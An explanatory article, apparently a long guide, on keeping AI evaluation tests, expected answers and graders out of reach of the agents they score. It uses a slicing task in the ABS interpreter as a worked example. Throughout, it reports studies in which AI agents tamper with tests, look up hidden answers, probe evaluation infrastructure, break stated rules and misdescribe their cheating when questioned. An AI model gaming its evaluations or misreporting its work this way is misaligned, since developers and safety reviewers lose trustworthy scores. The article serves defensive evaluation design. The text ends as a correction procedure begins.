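# Keeping evaluation tests and answers out of reach of the systems they judge

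## Tests, expected answers and the systems they judge

In an automated evaluation, a computer program decides how well a system has done a piece of work. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such evaluations to compare models, to train them and to choose which version to release. The method is cheap and repeatable. But the tests, the expected answers and the scoring program are files on a computer, and many of the systems that developers now evaluate can edit files. A system that can change the files used to score it can raise its score without getting better at the work.

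### One task from start to finish

A small programming task can introduce most of the vocabulary. It comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark (a published collection of tasks with a scoring method) of long engineering jobs in software repositories. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), a paper on secure grading, uses the task as its running example.

ABS is a small scripting language. Its interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, is written in Go. In the task, a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) has to add a "step" to how ABS slices text and lists. Once the feature works, "abcdef"[::2] takes every second letter, starting with the first, and gives "ace". A step of minus one reverses the sequence.

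The agent reads the instructions and edits the interpreter. It can try out its own expressions as it works, and these trials don't count toward its score. When it stops, its changed source files go to the grader, which builds the modified interpreter, runs it on the test inputs, compares the output with the stored answers and assigns a score.

| Part | Meaning | In the ABS task |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instructions and the starting environment | Add a step to slices |
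| System | Whatever is under evaluation | The coding agent |
| Candidate | The work that the system hands over | The changed source files of the interpreter |
| Grader | The program that runs the tests, applies the test oracle and assigns the score | The program that builds the interpreter, feeds it expressions and records the result |
| Test oracle | The rule that decides whether an output is correct | The result must be a piece of text equal to the stored one |
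| Ground truth | The expected answers, labels or outcomes | "ace" |
| Score | The grader's verdict, often summed over many tasks | Pass or fail |

"The system" usually means more than a model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with the software that gives it tools. It also distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. If a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should check the database for the reservation.

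In the original ABS test, a single file holds the input, the expected value "ace" and the code that compares the two. DeepSWE runs this file in a different environment from the one in which the agent worked, but it installs the agent's changes there first. The modified interpreter and the comparison then run inside the same program, and the report of a pass or a fail comes out of that program too. So the input, the expected value, the comparison and the report all sit within reach of code that the agent wrote. (Houlamy and colleagues' own design sends only the input into that environment and keeps "ace" outside it.)

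### The frozen set and the write path

A frozen set is a versioned collection of everything that determines a score, and it changes only through a recorded procedure outside the system's control. For the ABS task, it includes 12 tests, with 109 inputs in total, and the expected results. It must also include the comparison code, the program that launches the tests and the clean copy of the interpreter to which the grader applies the agent's changes. If any of these is left out, the score can change for a reason other than the agent's work. A wrong answer can still be corrected by issuing a new version.

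A write path is any direct or indirect way for a system to change something. Permission to edit the test file is a direct write path. Indirect ones are easier to overlook. In an attack on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent did not need to edit the tests. It replaced an ordinary software utility in its working environment, and the grader later relied on that utility. Grading in a clean copy of the environment, and copying in only the files the task asked for, prevents this.

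Even then one route remains, because the candidate is itself a program. Testing the new interpreter requires running it, and while it runs it can do whatever its environment permits. Houlamy and colleagues describe the agent as still acting through its code after it has finished its work.

### Tampering, leakage and weak tests

Suppose the agent never gets the slice step to work, so its interpreter returns "abcdef" for "abcdef"[::2] instead of "ace". The grader should fail the interpreter. A false pass, which is a passing verdict on work that does not solve the task, can still happen in several ways that need different remedies.

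One problem is tampering, which means changing the tests, the answers, the grader or its report so that the score no longer reflects the work. The agent or its code might change the stored answer from "ace" to "abcdef", make the comparison accept any value, or make the report show a pass whatever the comparison found. In each case the grader relies on something that the agent or its code can write to, so the remedy is to remove that write access.

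Leakage occurs when a system gains information about hidden tests or answers and uses it, without changing the test material. An agent that has seen the expected answer "ace" can make the interpreter return those three letters for that one expression. Every file in the frozen set remains unchanged, and the report is accurate because the interpreter did return "ace". Only a new test would expose the problem, such as "ghijkl"[::2], which should return "gik" but won't. The agent may not have had to break into anything to get the information. DeepSWE's tests are public, and Houlamy and colleagues point out that an agent may recall such material from its training data.

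A system can pass a weak test with wrong work, without changing the test or reading the answers. If the ABS task tested only "abcdef"[::2], an interpreter that takes every second letter whatever number the user types would pass, although a step of three should give "ad". The actual test includes a dozen expressions on text alone, including one with a step of minus one and one with a step of zero, which has to produce an error message.

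Software testing has an exact way of putting this. The term "test oracle" goes back to William Howden in 1978, according to Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the subject. Write D for the test oracle and G for an ideal judge who is always right, and let *a* stand for a record of what the tester fed to a program and what came back. The test oracle is sound if

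D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*),

that is, if everything it accepts is in fact correct. It is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), so that it accepts everything correct. A weak test is an unsound test oracle. Incompleteness does the opposite harm and fails good work: Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench that left the location of a file open while the tests looked for it in one particular place. Barr and colleagues call the ideal judge "the ground truth", which is stricter than the common usage followed here, where ground truth means the recorded answers. The recorded answers can be wrong. The ideal judge can't be, but outside trivial cases nobody has one to consult.

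Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to their secure grader, ran an adversarial agent on them, and found at least 34 whose own tests were weak enough to pass work that did not solve the task. One task is to count the tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) in a dataset. Its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, so a file containing many numbers can pass. Write protection would not fix this, but a test that required the file to contain only one number would.

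Tampering and leakage need separate defences, as Atinafu and Cohen (2026) showed experimentally in *RewardHackingAgents*. In their set-up, an agent edits code that trains a machine-learning model, and the score is the model's performance on held-out data. They ran scripted attacks of both kinds, with 120 runs per condition for each of two language models. When they computed the score with a clean outside copy of the evaluation code, tampering never affected it, but leakage always succeeded. When they instead blocked access to the held-out data during training and left the evaluation code editable, leakage always failed, but tampering always succeeded. Only the two defences together stopped both attacks. Because the attacks were scripted, the results show which defence stops which attack, but not how often an agent would attempt either.

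Hamin and Edelman use different categories in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. Their "solution contamination" is roughly leakage, but their "grader gaming" covers both tampering and the exploitation of weak tests. Their examples show why it helps to separate the two. In one, the grader relied on checks inside the code that the agent was free to edit. This was tampering, and protected checks would have prevented it. In another, the task called for exploiting a specific vulnerability, but agents crashed a server by brute force and the grader counted the crash as success. Those agents took advantage of a grading rule that was too loose, without changing anything in the grader.

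### Tampering without intent

None of the definitions above requires a system to plan its tampering, even though the word "tampering" suggests a plan. The clearest cases come from programs that cannot plan.

GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty software by artificial evolution. It makes many altered versions of the broken program, runs them against a set of tests, and breeds more offspring from the versions that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts of such methods, describes a GenProg experiment in which researchers scored each version by how closely its output matched a target stored in text files. After some generations, many versions suddenly got perfect scores, though they were still visibly broken. One version had deleted the target files, and the grader treated a missing target as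 a perfect match, so it gave full marks to that version and all the others. Storing the target where the programs under test cannot write, and counting a missing target as a failure, would prevent this.

The same collection describes a weak test. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. The winning repair returned an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

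Something close to leakage occurred when Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to climb. The test had not been altered, but it always supplied the same inputs, and selection had favored organisms that stopped copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared.

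These cases all combine variation with selection by score. If a variant happens to use a write path and this raises its score, selection will favour it just as it would favour an honest improvement, because selection depends only on the score. Intelligence probably shortens the search, since a language model that can read the grading code may find in one attempt what blind mutation would take generations to find. But both use the same write path, and the same repair works for both.

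### Threat models and the trusted side

Designers of secure systems begin with a threat model, a statement of who or what might spoil the result, what that adversary may know and do, and which parts of the setup the designers assume will work as intended. Evaluation designers can choose to treat the system being tested as the adversary without assuming anything about its motives.

Houlamy and colleagues describe their threat model in detail. Their adversary is the coding agent, which may have full information about how the grading works except for the hidden test data and the random numbers used to generate any inputs. Its code can take over the environment it runs in and fabricate results in the format the grader accepts. They also list exclusions, including bugs in the isolation software, misuse of network services that the task permits, weak tests, and answers that are already public.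 Atinafu and Cohen's threat model is shorter. Their agent can propose changes to any file in its workspace and read whatever the rules don't block, and they exclude escapes from the operating system.

To trust a component here means to depend on it, so the score is worthless if the component misbehaves. The trusted side of an evaluation is the set of machines, accounts and programs that the evaluation relies on to behave correctly and that the system cannot control. In the original ABS test, the evaluation relies on the program that compares the interpreter's answer with "ace", but the interpreter runs inside that program, so the system can control the program. Houlamy and colleagues trust the grading code that benchmark authors write but not the way most benchmarks run it, because even a correct comparison is useless if the system can overrule it.

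Houlamy and colleagues assume that containers, the lightweight partitions in which most agent benchmarks run, keep the agent in. They acknowledge that capable agents have already escaped from some, and they rely on developers to patch the flaws. The less confident a reader is that containers will hold, the less weight their security results deserve.

### Where the question arises

Researchers use benchmark scores to track progress, and companies use them to decide which model to deploy, so a false pass on the ABS task misleads whoever reads the results. NIST, the US standards institute, asks that scoring functions capture the evaluator's intent and resist subversion by the models under test. It considers subversion especially hard to prevent when those models are agents that can write and run code.

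In training by reward, a program has the model attempt many tasks and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If the interpreter passes because the agent broke the comparison, the adjustment strengthens whatever the agent did to break it. That change stays in the model after the one wrong verdict and may affect its behaviour on tasks whose graders are sound.

Some systems edit themselves in a loop. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe the usual form, in which an agent rewrites its own code, runs a test suite, keeps the version that passes more tests, and starts again. This is GenProg's procedure, but with a far more capable source of variation and with the agent itself under repair. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues built, also lets the evaluators improve. In its coding experiments, nine in ten of the accepted edits changed machinery that the agent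 writing the code shared with the agent reviewing it. As a safeguard, the system freezes evaluators between checkpoints and replaces one at a checkpoint only if, on a cautious estimate, the new evaluator does better on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. It then erases every score that the old evaluator gave. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that this ties the evaluation to what the fixed examples can measure.

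## Why a system must not be able to write to its own tests

People who run the ABS tests can't directly observe whether an agent is able to add a working step to slices, so they infer it from a pass. That inference holds only if a working interpreter is likely to pass and a broken one is likely to fail. If the agent can also write to the stored answers, the comparison or the report, it could pass by changing those instead of building the feature, and a reader couldn't tell from the score alone which it had done.

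Tampering might be tolerable if it stayed rare, but developers select and train systems for high scores, which favours whichever way of getting them takes less effort. To build the step feature, an agent has to work out how the interpreter handles slices, change it, and get the awkward cases right. That takes many actions and may still fail. Disabling a comparison may take one edit, and the same edit works whether the task is easy or impossible. A strong agent has little to gain from tampering on easy tasks, but as tasks get harder, honest work takes more effort while tampering takes about the same.

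The problem is worst when a model cannot solve a task. In training by reward, honest attempts at such a task get no reward, so training can only strengthen behaviour that produces a false pass. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes in *Background*, a chapter of Hamin and Edelman's review, that models may have learned such strategies in training before anyone evaluates them.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security exercise that staff had accidentally made unsolvable by misconfiguring it. One model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

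### What a pass is worth

Let *s* be the share of attempts that solve the task, and assume that all of these pass. Let *e* be the share of unsolved attempts that pass by accident, for example because a test is weak. The share of passes that are real solutions is then

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*).

Suppose *s* is 30% and *e* is 2%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 solve the task and pass. Of the other 700, 14 pass by accident. The measured pass rate is 31.4%, and 300 of the 314 passes (95.5%) are real solutions.

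Suppose the agent now gets write access and tampers successfully in 10% of its unsolved attempts, adding 70 false passes. Of the remaining 630 unsolved attempts, 2% still pass by accident, or 12.6 on average. The measured pass rate rises to 38.3%, and the share of passes that are real solutions falls to 78.4%. In the formula, 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *t*) replaces *e*, where *t* is the share of unsolved attempts with successful tampering.

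| Unsolved attempts with successful tampering | Measured pass rate | Passes that are real solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.4% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 38.3% | 78.4% |
| 50% | 65.7% | 45.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 30.0% |

The agent solves 30% of the tasks in every row. In the last row, every task passes, so a reader learns nothing from a pass, because the chance that the agent solved a given task is still 30%, the same as before seeing the result.

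An agent that solved 37% of tasks without tampering would also score 38.3%, so readers can't tell from the score whether an agent tampered or really improved. Tampering can also reverse a ranking. An agent that solves 35% of tasks without tampering scores 36.3%, which ranks it below the agent that solves 30% and tampers.

Tampering distorts results more on hard tasks. If the agent solves only 5% of them, the same rate of tampering more than doubles the pass rate, from 6.9% to 16.2%, and the share of real solutions among the passes drops from 72.5% to 30.8%. This is a problem for anyone who uses an evaluation to detect the first signs of a new ability.

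If developers train on these scores, they reward tampering. At a tampering rate of 10%, about 18% of the rewarded passes involve tampering, so the next version of the model will probably tamper more often, which moves it down the table.

### How often systems cheat

The 10% is an assumption. Four studies have measured how often systems cheat, though each counted something different.

CAISI searched transcripts from its earlier evaluations, using an AI tool to find cheating and people to check each success the tool reported. AISI had five models look for "flags", secret strings hidden in simulated computer systems, and used an automated monitor to find attempts to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models 23 flag-finding tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark. A language model and a pattern-matching program audited every run, and human reviewers settled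 the disagreements. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, planted clues that led agents towards material they were not supposed to read, such as another job candidate's work.

| Study | What it counted | Result | How much was tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, December 2025 | Runs that succeeded through cheating, on three benchmarks | 0.1% to 4.8%, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating | Models edited test files on 1 to 8 of 498 tasks each, never successfully |
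| AISI, July 2026 | Runs with an attempt to cheat, out of 475 per model | 7.8% to 14.1% per model | No separate figure |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, July 2026 | Runs with an attempt to cheat, out of 506 without a warning | 33.0% over all models | No such category |
| Phan and colleagues, September 2026 | Attempts to cheat, averaged over ten kinds of task | 11.2% to 77.9% per agent | No separate figure |

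Only CAISI's review gives a separate rate for tampering, measured on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in open-source software. Five models attempted 498 repairs each. All five edited the tests at least once, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so on eight tasks, or 1.6%. CAISI reports that none of these edits worked, because the grader restores the original test files before running them.

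The successes in CAISI's review mostly did not involve tampering. According to NIST's published summary, the 4.8% comes from agents that exploited a weak grading rule by crashing a server. Leakage, in which agents looked up answers or newer versions of the code, accounts for 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Another 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified consists of five runs in which o4-mini either removed checks from the code, which is tampering, or wrote special cases to satisfy the tests, which is not. CAISI calls all of these rates lower bounds, and the models were already old by late 2026.

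The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI's rates run from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Each of the five models made 475 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the exercise, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The searching and probing are attempts at leakage. The attacks could be attempts at either leakage or tampering, and AISI doesn't say how many of them aimed to change a score. Its monitor may also have missed some attempts.

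The 33.0% that Kouremetis and colleagues found is entirely leakage. They counted two kinds of cheating: searching the web for a published solution and reading the answer from the evaluation's own files. Of the 167 runs with cheating, 161 involved a web search. Their study is still useful for the calculation above because it separates successes from failed attempts. Of the 374 runs that did not end in a clean solution, 78 (21%) passed anyway, about twice the rate assumed for tampering. Only 63% of all passes were clean. The model might have solved some of those 78 honestly if it had not looked up the answer, so the true effect on the score was probably smaller.

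CheatBench has the highest rates, partly by design. In several of its tasks, honest work cannot earn the result the agent is after. The checker in a jigsaw-counting task, for instance, rejects the correct number of pieces and accepts only a planted wrong number. So the rates reflect what agents do after honest work has failed, when tampering helps most, and don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary jobs. Most of the cheating that Phan and colleagues define is leakage, such as opening a planted proof or reading a hidden marking scheme. In six of the ten categories, their definition also includes attempts to manipulate the scoring, but they don't report how many such attempts occurred. One category instead measures agents' tendency to shift a forecast towards what the user wants to hear.

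The range of cheating rates in CheatBench also depends heavily on which agents were tested. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported on 22 September that the lowest rate in the first published results was 48.2%. The 11.2% rate is from Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, and the next lowest rate in the paper is 39%. The software around a model also affects its rate. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with Meta's own software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

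Other measurements also combine tampering with other shortcuts. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks whose shortcuts included tampering with evaluation functions, skipping checks, and guessing answers from nearby data. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, combines tampering with the scorer and several other shortcuts in one rate. That rate ranges from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

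These studies don't establish a general tampering rate, and the 10% might be far too high or too low for a particular agent. The one direct measurement, 1.6% at most, comes from a setting where tampering could not work, so it shouldn't be used to predict the rate where tampering does work, especially after training that rewards it. CAISI also notes that in early 2025 researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw models modify tests or scoring code and cheat in other ways, and that these attempts often succeeded.

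It's also unclear whether more capable models will cheat less. AISI and Kouremetis and colleagues found no relation between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and AISI attributes the differences largely to training. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than current ones on four matched kinds of task, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. There were exceptions, such as GPT-5 cheating on 95% of the tasks that asked where a photograph was taken. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a well-behaved model's successor will also behave well.

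### Telling the system not to cheat

Protecting a grader takes engineering work, unlike telling a system in its prompt not to cheat. If such instructions worked, write access to the tests might not matter much.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues ran their tasks under three conditions. In the first, they gave the model no rule against cheating. In the second, they told it to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the evaluation's files. In the third, they listed the prohibited actions, said that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure. Models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs under the first condition, 18.6% under the second, and 8.5% under the third. They solved 26.1%, 36.0%, and 34.4% of tasks without cheating, so the warnings did not make them worse at the work. Apparently some models that looked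 up answers could have found them honestly.

Part of the first drop probably came from clarifying what was allowed. The models in the first condition had web search and no rule against using it, so they may have treated some of what counted as cheating in the study as ordinary research. That doesn't explain the third condition, where eight of the 22 models still passed at least one task by cheating, and in seven cases a model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

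Individual models also differed widely from the average. Claude Opus 4.8 went from attempts on 65.2% of tasks to none, while Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% throughout. Each model tried each task only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn that a difference of four tasks or fewer out of 23 may be chance, but the drop for Opus 4.8 was 15 tasks, far above that threshold.

Phan and colleagues found a similar spread when they added a short reminder to their prompts. "Don't cheat!" reduced GPT-6 Astra's average from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. When the reminder asked Gemini to do its own work, its average was 79.6%, slightly higher than with no reminder. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data of machine-learning tasks. Agents took them in 57.1% of runs, and telling them not to barely helped. By contrast, Kouremetis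 and colleagues note that stricter instructions cut cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with contradictory tests, from over 85% to as little as 1%.

These results concern leakage and other shortcuts far more than tampering, so they can't show how well a warning would protect a writable test. If a warning reduced tampering by the same proportion as the severest prompt achieved here, the 10% in the earlier calculation would fall to about 2.6%, and 90.5% of passes would be real solutions, compared with 78.4% at the original rate and 95.5% without tampering. That estimate may be optimistic. Under the severest prompt, web searches fell from 161 runs to 25, but runs in which a model searched the evaluation's own files rose from 15 to 20, and seven models did this that had not done it before. The increase is small enough to be noise, but the warning clearly had less effect on these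 file searches, the behaviour that came closest to the grader, than on web searches.

Models are also harder to compare when one follows a rule and another ignores it, because their scores then differ for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends both stating the rules clearly and enforcing them, so that a model can't gain by ignoring them. Instructions also have no effect on a program like GenProg, which can't read them.

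If a system can write to its own tests, evaluators need a reliable way to catch it tampering with them, and asking the model is not reliable. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when questioned. Their written reasoning was not much better as evidence, since Claude Opus 4.7 produced none for 87% of its cheating actions, according to The Decoder. Reviewing transcripts does catch a good deal of cheating, and both institutes rely on it, but a reviewer can miss an edit to a test. If the system's edits cannot reach the grader, a missed edit does no harm.

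Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench co-author, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that instructions can sometimes manage cheating well because developers have made models follow them so closely. But he expects smarter systems to find new ways around them.

### Honest reasons to edit a test

Programmers often have good reasons to change tests. Suppose the ABS repository contained a test that expects an error for a slice with a step. Once the new feature works, that test is out of date, and a competent engineer would replace it and add tests for the new behaviour. An agent that may not edit or add tests can't do the job properly, so an evaluation with that rule leaves out part of real engineering work.

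The solution is to keep two sets of tests. The agent gets working tests, which it can run, rewrite or delete as the job requires. The evaluator keeps the judging tests, which belong to the frozen set, and only these determine the score. The two sets may start out identical, but changes to the working tests must not affect the judging tests.

SWE-bench Verified already does a simple version of this when it restores the test files before grading, so the evaluator doesn't have to judge motives. Phan and colleagues point out that contradictory tests can lead an agent to repair them and openly say so, which is hardly cheating. Such a repair can be hard to distinguish from tampering if the evaluator sees only the change to the file. When the tests used for grading are separate, neither affects the score, and a reviewer can consider the agent's reasons later.

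Restoring the test files is not enough, because the frozen set includes more than those files. In CAISI's review, a model called o3 tried to make the tests use a different copy of the code it was supposed to repair, but this also failed. The tests an agent works with can also reveal what the judging tests will check. CAISI suggests adding checks that the agent has not seen, with different values. These checks must still follow from the task's instructions, or they will fail honest work over details the agent could not have known.

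An agent that finds an error in a judging test should have a way to report it. The owner of the frozen set can then correct the test and regrade every affected candidate. If the agent could correct the test directly, it would be deciding whether its own objection was valid.

In some tasks, the agent's job is to write tests, for example for the slice feature. Those tests are then the candidate, so the grader needs some other ground truth. It can run the tests on a correct interpreter and on several that someone has deliberately broken, and count how often they accept the correct one and reject the broken ones. The agent can write any test it likes, provided that it cannot change those interpreters or the record of which ones are broken.

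## What belongs in the frozen set, and how it is corrected

Restoring the ABS test files before grading protects the inputs and expected results, but other things also affect whether a working interpreter passes. The table gives a possible change to each that leaves "ace" and the other stored answers unchanged.

| Part of the frozen set | Possible change | How the score moves |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text no longer mentions negative steps | Agents leave them out and fail the tests that use them |
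| Inputs | The test with a step of zero disappears | An interpreter that crashes on zero passes |
| Scoring code | The comparison starts to ignore capital letters | An interpreter that returns "ACE" passes |
| Tolerance (the error that the grader allows in a numerical answer) | It grows from 0.001 to 0.1 | In a task that asks for pi, 3.2 passes |
| Random seed (the number that fixes which "random" inputs a program generates) | A new seed gives different inputs | A faulty interpreter passes if the new inputs miss its fault |
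| Test-runner configuration | The runner repeats each failed test once | An unreliable interpreter that passes a test half the time now passes it three times in four |
| Dependencies (outside libraries that the code uses) | A library rewords an error message | A correct interpreter fails a test that compares the wording |
| Environment image (a stored copy of the operating system and installed programs) | The image has a different version of Go | An interpreter that used to build may no longer build |
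| Judge model (a language model that marks work where a fixed comparison won't do) | The provider releases a stricter version | The same work gets lower marks |

The expected answers belong in the set as well. If "ace" becomes "ac", every correct interpreter fails.

Anyone who sees only the scores could mistake these changes for changes in the agents. *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a guide to Inspect Evals (AISI's public collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks), gives this risk as a reason to check version numbers before comparing results.

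The list of tasks needs freezing too. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but some don't run reliably on every evaluator's machines, for instance when a test needs network access. According to the *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI uses 484. Leaving out the other 16 could move a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and probably moves it much less, since earlier runs had solved 11 of them at least once.

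Dependencies cause a lot of trouble. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Of these, 43% had broken because a software package, public web service or web page had changed since the benchmark's release, although nobody had touched the tests. The repairers removed the dependency where they could and otherwise pinned it to an exact version. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, needs pinning because a model submits its answer as a short Python function. The instructions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* give the exact versions of eight libraries that models can use.

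Scoring code can drift in the same way if the grader imports it from a project that people are still editing. The autolab-ai tool *hills*, which freezes an evaluation before an agent works on it unsupervised, avoids this by copying the scoring code into the frozen folder.

### What storing files cannot freeze

If a task sends an agent to a live website, the correct answer can change whenever the site's owner edits the page. Evaluators can prevent this by saving a copy of the page and serving it from inside the test environment. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI goes further and cuts off network access, which also stops agents from looking up solutions. But a test without network access can't measure how well an agent uses the web. Terminal-Bench 3.0 keeps internet access because, according to its makers, they want to see agents with their full set of tools. As a result, pages will change and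 solutions will appear online. Version 4.0 dropped two tasks because their solutions were public.

A judge model that runs on its provider's servers is harder to keep fixed, because the provider can alter or withdraw it. Evaluators can request a dated version if the provider offers one, save every verdict with the version's name, and periodically have the judge regrade a batch of old answers. If the grades shift, the judge has probably changed. Evaluators could instead store a copy of a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) are public, though it may be a worse judge. Even then, a change to the grader's settings can result in a different judge being used. A sample entry in Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* records a fix to how StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, selects its judge model.

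Hardware and timing also affect scores. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic reports that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results didn't match the official leaderboard. Both setups used the same memory and processor figures for each task, but Anthropic's killed a container as soon as it went over its limit, while the leaderboard's allowed brief excesses.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no cap. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement. Up to about three times the specified resources, fewer containers crashed but the score changed only within noise, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent could use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large libraries. In a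 similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

So an evaluation has to specify both its limits and how it enforces them. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed allocation and a higher limit at which the container stops, with the two chosen so that scores at either level differ by no more than noise. Its staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because traffic slowed the model's responses, though they didn't measure this properly. Evaluators can reduce such effects by using dedicated machines or spreading runs over several days. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour limit, and its makers report that leading models now rarely or never run out of time. When speed is part of a task's score, hills records the hardware with each result and doesn't rank scores from different graphics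 processors against each other.

Freezing the test set removes one source of variation in scores, but evaluators still have to repeat runs because the agents themselves vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs from three models on SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. The variation remained when they set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero.

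### Errors that freezing preserves

Freezing a test set also preserves any wrong answers in it. Three audits in 2026 found many more errors in well-known benchmarks than earlier checks had suggested.

SWE-bench Verified was itself a corrected version of SWE-bench. Engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three people on each, and OpenAI published the best 500 in August 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

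In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific details that the instructions left open. One task's tests required a function name that wasn't in the instructions, so many correct solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instructions. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

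The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. If its reviewers were right, though, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed. Epoch AI had previously estimated 5% to 10%.

Auditing only the failures also tends to miss weak tests, which let wrong work pass. OpenAI's next audit, in July 2026, screened all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about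 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. This time the audit did find weak tests, which the engineers chose as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

Models can pass broken tasks. The top pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, but by the lower count of broken tasks, 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these may have had weak tests. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered the details that an overly strict test required. In its earlier audit, OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could recall specific wording or solutions from some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

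FrontierMath had an even larger gap between the first estimate of errors and the final count. According to Epoch AI, expert mathematicians had checked each problem before it went into the set, and second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the set, and on 12 June Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together were 42% of the original 350. Better tools may explain part of the gap. OpenAI says that models can now find benchmark flaws that would previously have taken people too long to find.

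These corrections changed scores more than rankings. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's newsletter, reported higher scores across the board on the corrected FrontierMath, with models ranked in a similar order. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in an abstract also titled *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents before and after the Terminal-Bench repairs and found that scores rose by up to 12 percentage points. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. So these errors matter less when choosing between two agents than when judging whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI uses its evaluation results in safety decisions, and tests that reject correct work make a model look less capable than it is.

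### Correcting an error

Suppose the stored answer for "abcdef"[::3] in the ABS task is "ae" instead of "ad". A correct interpreter fails that test, and its agent notices the mistake when it gets the result. A safe correction has five steps.

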